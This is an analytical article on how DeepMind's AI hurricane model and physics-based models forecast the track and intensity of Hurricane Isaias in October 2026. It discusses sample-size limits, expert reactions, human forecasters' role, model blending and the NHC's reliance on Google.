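Papin called the intensity forecast "somewhat tricky" in the National Hurricane Center's Discussion 7. The 30°C water and moist air favoured strengthening, but wind shear was already about 20 knots, and aircraft crews kept finding and losing the eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around a hurricane's eye. Papin expected the shear to stay about the same for a day and then jump to 40 to 50 knots in the last 12 to 24 hours before landfall. On 9 October, the Associated Press's *El Niño's storm-killer winds and climate's warming waters in fight over future* (2026) described the storm's future strength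 as a contest between El Niño's winds and the warm Gulf.

Isaias would arrive much weaker if the shear reached its core six hours earlier than expected, but it could strike near its peak if the shear came six hours later. A model could therefore forecast the sea temperature, moisture and eventual shear correctly and still get the winds at the coast wrong if its timing for the shear was off by a few hours.

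The NHC's peak forecast on Thursday morning was about 10 knots too low. Official forecasts have an average error of 7 knots at 24 hours and 10 at 48, so the miss was slightly larger than usual for a peak roughly a day away. Papin had forecast that morning that the storm would strengthen by 25 knots, from 70. It strengthened by about 35 knots in a little over a day, which is close to the NHC's threshold for rapid intensification.

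GDMI's wind forecast was probably too low as well. Papin wrote that his forecast for the strengthening phase was near the top of the guidance and close to GDMI and HCCA, so most of the other aids must have predicted weaker winds. If GDMI's winds were slightly below his, that alone would have made the official forecast more accurate than GDMI's.

The forecast for landfall was better. Papin expected winds of 105 mph at 1 p.m. on Friday, followed by some weakening as the shear increased. Isaias strengthened more than he predicted, but it then also weakened more, losing at least 15 mph, so its winds at the coast were close to his forecast.

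By Friday morning, the risk was that forecasts would overestimate the storm. Both versions of HAFS suggested that Isaias might reach Category 4, which starts at 130 mph. Lowry reported that HAFS-B forecast 140 mph winds for early that afternoon, only a few hours ahead, which was 20 mph above the observed peak. HAFS and DeepMind's 1,000-member ensemble both correctly forecast that the storm would weaken before it reached the coast.

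The earlier DeepMind forecast, from 6 October, holds up fairly well. In about 33% of its members, Isaias became a major hurricane and then weakened below that strength before landfall, as it did in reality. In another 45% it never became a major hurricane, and in 22% it was still one at the coast. The outcome is compatible with those odds but also with many others, and one storm can't show whether a 55% chance of a major hurricane was right.

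Timing errors also affect intensity scores. At 1 a.m. on Saturday, Isaias had been inland for four and a half hours and was weakening fast. A forecast that brought the storm ashore a day late would still have shown a hurricane over the Gulf at that hour, so its intensity error would have been large even if it had predicted the storm's peak perfectly.

### How much one storm can show

Isaias provided very few forecasts to score, because the NHC counts only those made once a storm exists, and this one reached land just over three days after it became a depression. Counting one forecast every six hours gives the totals below, next to the Atlantic samples that Cangialosi and colleagues used to compare GDMI's track forecasts with other models' in 2025:

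| Hours ahead | Isaias forecasts for times before landfall | Atlantic forecasts in the 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 193 |
| 24 | 10 | 170 |
| 48 | 6 | 135 |
| 72 | 2 | 103 |
| 96 | 0 | 78 |
| 120 | 0 | 59 |

If the NHC also scores the position at 1 a.m. on Saturday, Isaias would have one more forecast at each range up to 72 hours. HurriLab may also have included runs from before the depression formed. Even so, the result that drew the most attention, DeepMind's accuracy three days ahead, depends on a handful of runs. Under the NHC's rules, Isaias adds nothing to the model's record at four and five days, the ranges at which the model had its largest lead over the official forecast in early September.

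Those few forecasts also weren't independent. Two runs that start six hours apart contain nearly the same ridge and trough, so a model that misplaces either one in the first run will usually misplace it in the second. The 50 members of an ensemble aren't 50 separate tests either, because they share a model and are checked against the same outcome.

The AI ensembles all leaned east and the physics-based ones leaned west, so Isaias is closer to one comparison between two groups than to five separate results. If the groups were equally good, the AI models would win such a comparison about half the time. The size of the physics-based models' errors is more informative than the win, but it is better evidence of how badly those models handled this storm than of how well DeepMind's will handle the next one.

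Isaias attracted attention because the models disagreed sharply and a US coast was in danger, so it wasn't a random choice of storm. The hurricane in DeepMind's September forecasts never formed, so it won't appear in any comparison of this kind.

The storm's positions and winds are still preliminary. HurriLab had to use estimates made during the storm or just after it, as the National Hurricane Center (NHC) does in its own early scoring. The *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview*, for example, used real-time best-track data. A later correction of 5 or 10 nautical miles would barely affect the gap of more than 100 between a landfall in Mississippi and one at Destin, but it could change the order of DeepMind's nearly tied versions. Intensity comparisons are more sensitive to corrections, because a 5-knot change to the peak might be as large as the difference between GDMI and the official forecast.

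HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, also had a stake in the result. The National Hurricane Center (2026) lists him in a staff biography as the officer responsible for bringing new science and technology into its operations. HurriLab says on its website that he led the integration of an AI forecast model at NOAA. He started the company in June, four months before Isaias, to offer products that turn model output into forecasts of risk. A success for AI models reflects well on his work at the NHC and may help his business.

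Other evidence still supports the ranking. Brennan separately ranked DeepMind's model first for track. NHC bulletins from before landfall also show that the AI models were farther east than the physics-based models, and the storm came ashore in the east. HurriLab could hardly have put the physics-based models ahead as a group by choosing a different score. Smaller differences in its ranking, such as DeepMind's margin over the European AI ensemble, depend more on how it did the calculations.

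After Hurricane Melissa in 2025, Hogsett warned against reading much into any model's performance in a single storm and said that results over a whole season mattered more, according to the California television station KION. A Google DeepMind representative gave the same warning.

### The season's figures after Isaias

Lowry reported that, as of mid-October, DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official NHC track forecast in James Franklin's updated scores across all the season's storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

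This is stronger evidence of skill than the Isaias result because it covers many more storms, but it comes mostly from the eastern Pacific. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), that basin had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, eight of them major, while the Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane. Isaias contributed no four- or five-day forecasts and only two or three at 72 hours, so it can hardly have changed the combined averages at those ranges.

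The Pacific season also became a harder test of the model as the year went on. The eastern and central Pacific together set a record for accumulated cyclone energy, which combines the strength and duration of a season's storms. The total was 359.5, up from the previous record of 318 in 2018. Hurricane Polo, which formed after Franklin's early-September figures, reached a central pressure of 892 millibars, the second-lowest on record in the eastern Pacific. Because the model forecast rapid strengthening so poorly in 2025, storms like Polo will show more about its intensity forecasts than Isaias can.

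As of early December, the NHC doesn't appear to have published a verification of its 2026 forecasts or its Tropical Cyclone Report on Isaias. The verification report for the 2025 season, by Cangialosi and colleagues, is dated 30 March 2026, so the full report on 2026 may not appear until spring 2027. The Isaias report should give the NHC's final estimates of the storm's track and peak winds, and may compare GDMI's errors with those of the official forecast.

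## October 2026: how meteorologists judged the AI forecast

The meteorologists who commented publicly on Isaias generally agreed that DeepMind's model had forecast its track well, but drew different lessons from this. The discussion started on 8 October, the day before landfall, when CNN ran a story about Google's AI and Isaias. The New York Times followed on 9 October. Lowry wrote that AI hurricane models had "finally hit the mainstream".

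His own verdict was the most enthusiastic. He told Meszaros that DeepMind's was "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen". He was judging the model's whole record, which supports his claim better on track than on intensity. HCCA had the lowest intensity errors in early September 2026. James Franklin had told Michigan Public (2025) that the model was the best guidance of that year.

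Lowry also said that AI developers were making advances in one year that would once have taken ten. The Nature paper reports a gain equal to about a decade of progress, but that was a single jump from older systems to DeepMind's and doesn't show that the model will improve as much every year.

Wallace Hogsett, the former NHC science officer who now runs HurriLab, told Lowry that he saw "a big jump in skill compared to the past few decades", though he didn't expect a perfect weather model in his lifetime. Current NHC officials were more restrained. Dan Brown, its operations chief, said the AI models did "quite well for track", according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report. Michael Brennan, the director, said DeepMind's model still needed some work.

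The AFP report also credits the model with identifying Isaias as a potential tropical cyclone around 29 September, a full week before it formed. But Truchelut wrote that the AI models moved away from forecasting a storm later that week, so the early signal may not have lasted. A week's notice is less useful if forecasters can't tell which early signals to believe, and DeepMind's ensemble had given good odds to a September hurricane that never came.

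### Trusting a model nobody can explain

Brian McNoldy was impressed that "the new kid on the block" had become the best model so quickly, but uneasy at not knowing why it was right. Knowing the reason for a forecast helps a forecaster judge whether to trust it. If a model predicts that a storm will turn north on Friday because a trough will arrive by then, a forecaster who knows this can check whether the trough is on schedule and discount the forecast if it isn't. With only the predicted track and the model's past scores, the forecaster knows how often the model is wrong but can't tell whether it is wrong this time.

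Hogsett had raised the same difficulty before Isaias, while still at the NHC. He told the National Weather Service that AI systems were changing quickly, so forecasters constantly had to work out why a model had produced its result. He expected research to give a more complete answer in a few years.

One reply is that testing can justify trust without an explanation. Norcross said confidence in the model grew this way, first from tests on past storms and then over the 2025 season. This is a good argument for storms like those the model has been tested on. It is weaker for a very unusual storm, because past scores are a poor guide and forecasters would most want to know how the model produced its forecast.

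Physics-based models can also be hard to understand. Scientists know the equations, but this didn't help forecasters see on 7 October that the models had Isaias too far west, and the cause of the error is still unclear. The equations help researchers investigate errors afterwards, because they can change one process and run the model again. Researchers with access to DeepMind's network could do something similar by changing its starting conditions.

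Lowry's phrase "black box" is fair for the network's calculations, because nobody can yet explain why it put the ridge and the trough where it did. The phrase is less fair for the forecasts, because the network produces full maps of wind and pressure. Anyone who has the maps can see where it puts the ridge and the trough and compare those positions with new observations.

Lowry also pointed out that most of the people building these models are software engineers, not meteorologists, though NHC forecasters did help with DeepMind's.

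Brown partly answered McNoldy's question by saying that AI models seem to be good at "quickly predicting shifts in complex steering patterns". That fits Isaias, which had to turn from east to north, and one reviewer's impression that DeepMind's biggest track gains came where storms changed direction. The mistimed forecast of Erin's turn in 2025 is evidence against it. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the models separately on forecasts made before a turn and forecasts made during steady motion. If Brown is right, forecasters would know when to give the model more weight, even without knowing how it works.

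The Isaias forecast prompted this argument but does little to settle it, since an accurate forecast of one storm can't show whether the model had learned how ridges and troughs steer hurricanes or was right partly by luck.

### What human forecasters add

A month before Isaias, Lowry (2026) pointed out in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that DeepMind's model (GDMI) had beaten the NHC's "human-refined" track forecasts at most ranges for the second year running. The NHC's track forecasts might often be more accurate if it published GDMI's unchanged.

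Brennan defended the current method by telling Meszaros that every storm is difficult in its own way, so the NHC uses a blend of the best models. He also said that people must turn the result into something the public can use. A computer can blend models too, as HCCA does, so his first point isn't an argument for human forecasters. The blend's better intensity forecast for Isaias supports blending, but without figures for HCCA it's hard to tell how much the forecasters contributed.

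Brown argued more directly for human forecasters, telling eNCA that a single model's forecast of track or intensity can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists use their experience to judge which models are handling a particular storm well. He added that an algorithm doesn't analyze live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

Brown's last point is partly right. The analysis that DeepMind's model starts from can include aircraft measurements, but its 28-km grid loses much of the detail in a hurricane's core. Forecasters use those measurements directly, as they did when they upgraded Isaias to a hurricane. But WeatherNext 3 already takes in live satellite images, so at least the part of his argument about satellites may not hold for long.

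Brennan's better argument is about the hazards. Forecasters have to translate a track and a wind speed into surge heights, wind risks and warnings, and track error doesn't measure how well they do it. The official track for Isaias missed Destin, yet the hurricane warning covered the town. Software may take over some of this work too. Hogsett expected AI models to soon produce thousands of possible outcomes for each storm, which would help to estimate the risk from each hazard. Even with perfect probabilities, someone would still have to decide whether, say, a 10% chance of hurricane winds justifies a warning. That depends on how much harm an unnecessary evacuation would do compared with a missed one.

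When the National Weather Service asked Hogsett whether AI would replace hurricane forecasters, he answered with "a resounding 'no'". He said the number of tools was growing faster than he had ever seen, so somebody had to make sense of them and give the public one coherent message. Brown and Brennan run the service they were defending, and Hogsett still worked there when he said this. Lowry, a former NHC adviser, wasn't worried either and called AI "a boon for our business".

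Independent forecasters had to make the same judgment about Isaias, but had no duty to issue warnings. On Wednesday morning, The Eyewall didn't choose between the two groups of models, and expected them to converge that day because the storm's centre had just re-formed. Early on Thursday, Philippe Papin still described a split. Later that morning, The Eyewall said it was fairly confident in the track and forecast landfall near Mobile or Pensacola, which, like the NHC's forecast, was too far west.

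Isaias gives mixed evidence on the value of human forecasters. Their caution may have made the official track forecast worse, but their warnings helped Destin.

### Whether physics-based models are still worth running

None of these experts proposed switching off the physics-based models, but the European and American ensembles forecast Isaias so badly that it's reasonable to ask why anyone still needs them.

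Brown answered that the AI models were trained on a baseline built with physics-based models. DeepMind's model also needs a conventional analysis to start each forecast. This is a strong reason to keep funding observations and data assimilation, including the short physics-based forecasts that serve as a first guess. It's a much weaker reason to run dozens of physics-based forecasts out to two weeks, which the AI model doesn't use. Assimilation may also come to use AI. Norcross told Kearney that the next frontier was to develop AI for that step and test it against current methods.

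Intensity forecasting used to be a stronger argument for physics-based models. Meteorologists argued that a model had to capture the storm's core, and the exchange of energy between air and ocean, to forecast its strength. According to Local 10, forecasters made slow progress on intensity over the past 15 years, largely thanks to fine-grid hurricane models such as HAFS and its predecessor HWRF. Brennan says intensity errors are now about half what they were during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and he credits better models and better satellite and aircraft data. Much of that improvement came before DeepMind's model existed.

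DeepMind's 2025 results weakened that argument, but fine-grid models can still be useful. NOAA reported that its next-generation hurricane model had accurately predicted Erin. Isaias doesn't settle the matter, because both AI and fine-grid models had trouble predicting its strength.

Another reason to keep the physics-based models is that they make different mistakes. For example, most models showed Hurricane Imelda hitting the Carolinas in September 2025, while DeepMind's consistently predicted that it would turn sharply right and head out to sea, as it did. But Jeff Berardelli, a television meteorologist in Tampa, pointed out that the Canadian and German models, both physics-based, had generally shown the same track as DeepMind's, as had the European AI model. Forecasters unsure whether to trust DeepMind's prediction therefore had support for it from physics-based models.

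A less accurate model can even improve a better one's forecast if their errors are different enough. Suppose the better model has a typical error of a and gets weight w, and the other has a typical error of b and gets the rest. If neither has a constant bias, the typical error of the blend is:

√[w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. At 72 hours in the 2025 Atlantic season, GDMI's average track error was 66.5 nautical miles and the European physics-based model's was 102.7. Using those averages as rough values for a and b gives these results, in nautical miles:

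| Correlation between errors | Half GDMI, half European model | 80% GDMI, 20% European model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 83 | 72 |

If the two models' errors are unrelated, even an equal blend is more accurate than GDMI alone. At a correlation of 0.5, an equal blend is clearly less accurate than GDMI alone, and giving the European model a fifth of the weight makes almost no difference. At 0.9, both blends are less accurate. The real correlation would have to be estimated from the models' past errors, and it probably varies with the type of storm. Hogsett's argument that the two kinds of model complement each other can be right even though one is much more accurate, but it doesn't justify equal weights.

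Blending the models probably made the official track forecast for Isaias worse, since it missed on the same side as the physics-based models. That is a reason to give the physics-based models less weight for the next storm of this kind, but it is weak evidence about how to weight them for storms in which DeepMind's model is wrong.

Energy use isn't a reason to prefer the physics-based models either. The AFP report begins with the common complaint that AI data centres use a great deal of energy and worsen climate change. That complaint is about the data-centre boom as a whole, and Isaias has no bearing on it. Each forecast takes about a minute, so a 64-member DeepMind ensemble takes roughly an hour on one chip. Training takes extra energy, but running a model of this kind each day uses little.

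### Relying on a private company

The NHC's reliance on Google has grown quickly. Brown says the center began using AI models in operations in late June 2025. DeepMind's model is now part of some consensus aids, so it influences the guidance even for forecasters who never look at GDMI itself. The NHC is working with Google on the model's successor. Neither Brown nor Brennan expressed concern about the arrangement in their interviews after Isaias.

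The NHC already depends on an outside supplier, the European Centre, whose forecasts it has used for years. But the Centre is a public body that governments pay to forecast the weather, whereas Google can change its priorities, its terms or the model itself for commercial reasons.

Isaias gives some evidence of what would happen if Google's forecasts suddenly stopped. The NHC also uses AI models from the European Centre and the US National Weather Service, and their ensembles leaned east as well. Without DeepMind's forecast, forecasters would still have had a warning that the storm might come ashore in Alabama or Florida, but neither of the other ensembles predicted the track as accurately.

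Frequent updates are a less obvious risk. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, while traditional models are updated once a year at best. He meant this as praise, and faster improvement is useful, but each version has its own track record. If Google replaces a model every few months, forecasters may be trusting a version that has never been used through a hurricane season. NOAA evaluates each new version, which reduces the risk, though good results on past storms don't guarantee good live forecasts. Running the old version alongside the new one for a season would help.

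Google's own interests may keep it working on hurricanes even if the NHC isn't an important customer. Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's cyclone research, told AFP that the company has no separate hurricane model and uses its everyday weather model, pushed to its limits. He said DeepMind strives to forecast extreme weather well because it is the hardest test, and that "everything will follow" from getting it right. However, the NHC uses storm positions and winds from special outputs that Google added to the general model, and Google would have to keep maintaining them.

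In August, Google DeepMind (2026) said that its model had helped the NHC make "a historic forecast" for Melissa. Google didn't respond to NPR's questions for an October story about Isaias, and Alet's comments to AFP two weeks later were about the model in general. Brennan and Brown instead explained publicly how the model had done on Isaias. That is proper for an official forecast, since the NHC decides what to issue. But they could report only how well the model performed, and the public still doesn't know which version the NHC used.

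The NHC also helps to develop the model it evaluates, so it has a stake in the model's success. Other people can easily check the track forecasts, and Franklin and McNoldy have both published their own comparisons. Outsiders would find it harder to check why the model failed in a particular storm, because they would need access to the network and the exact data it started from.
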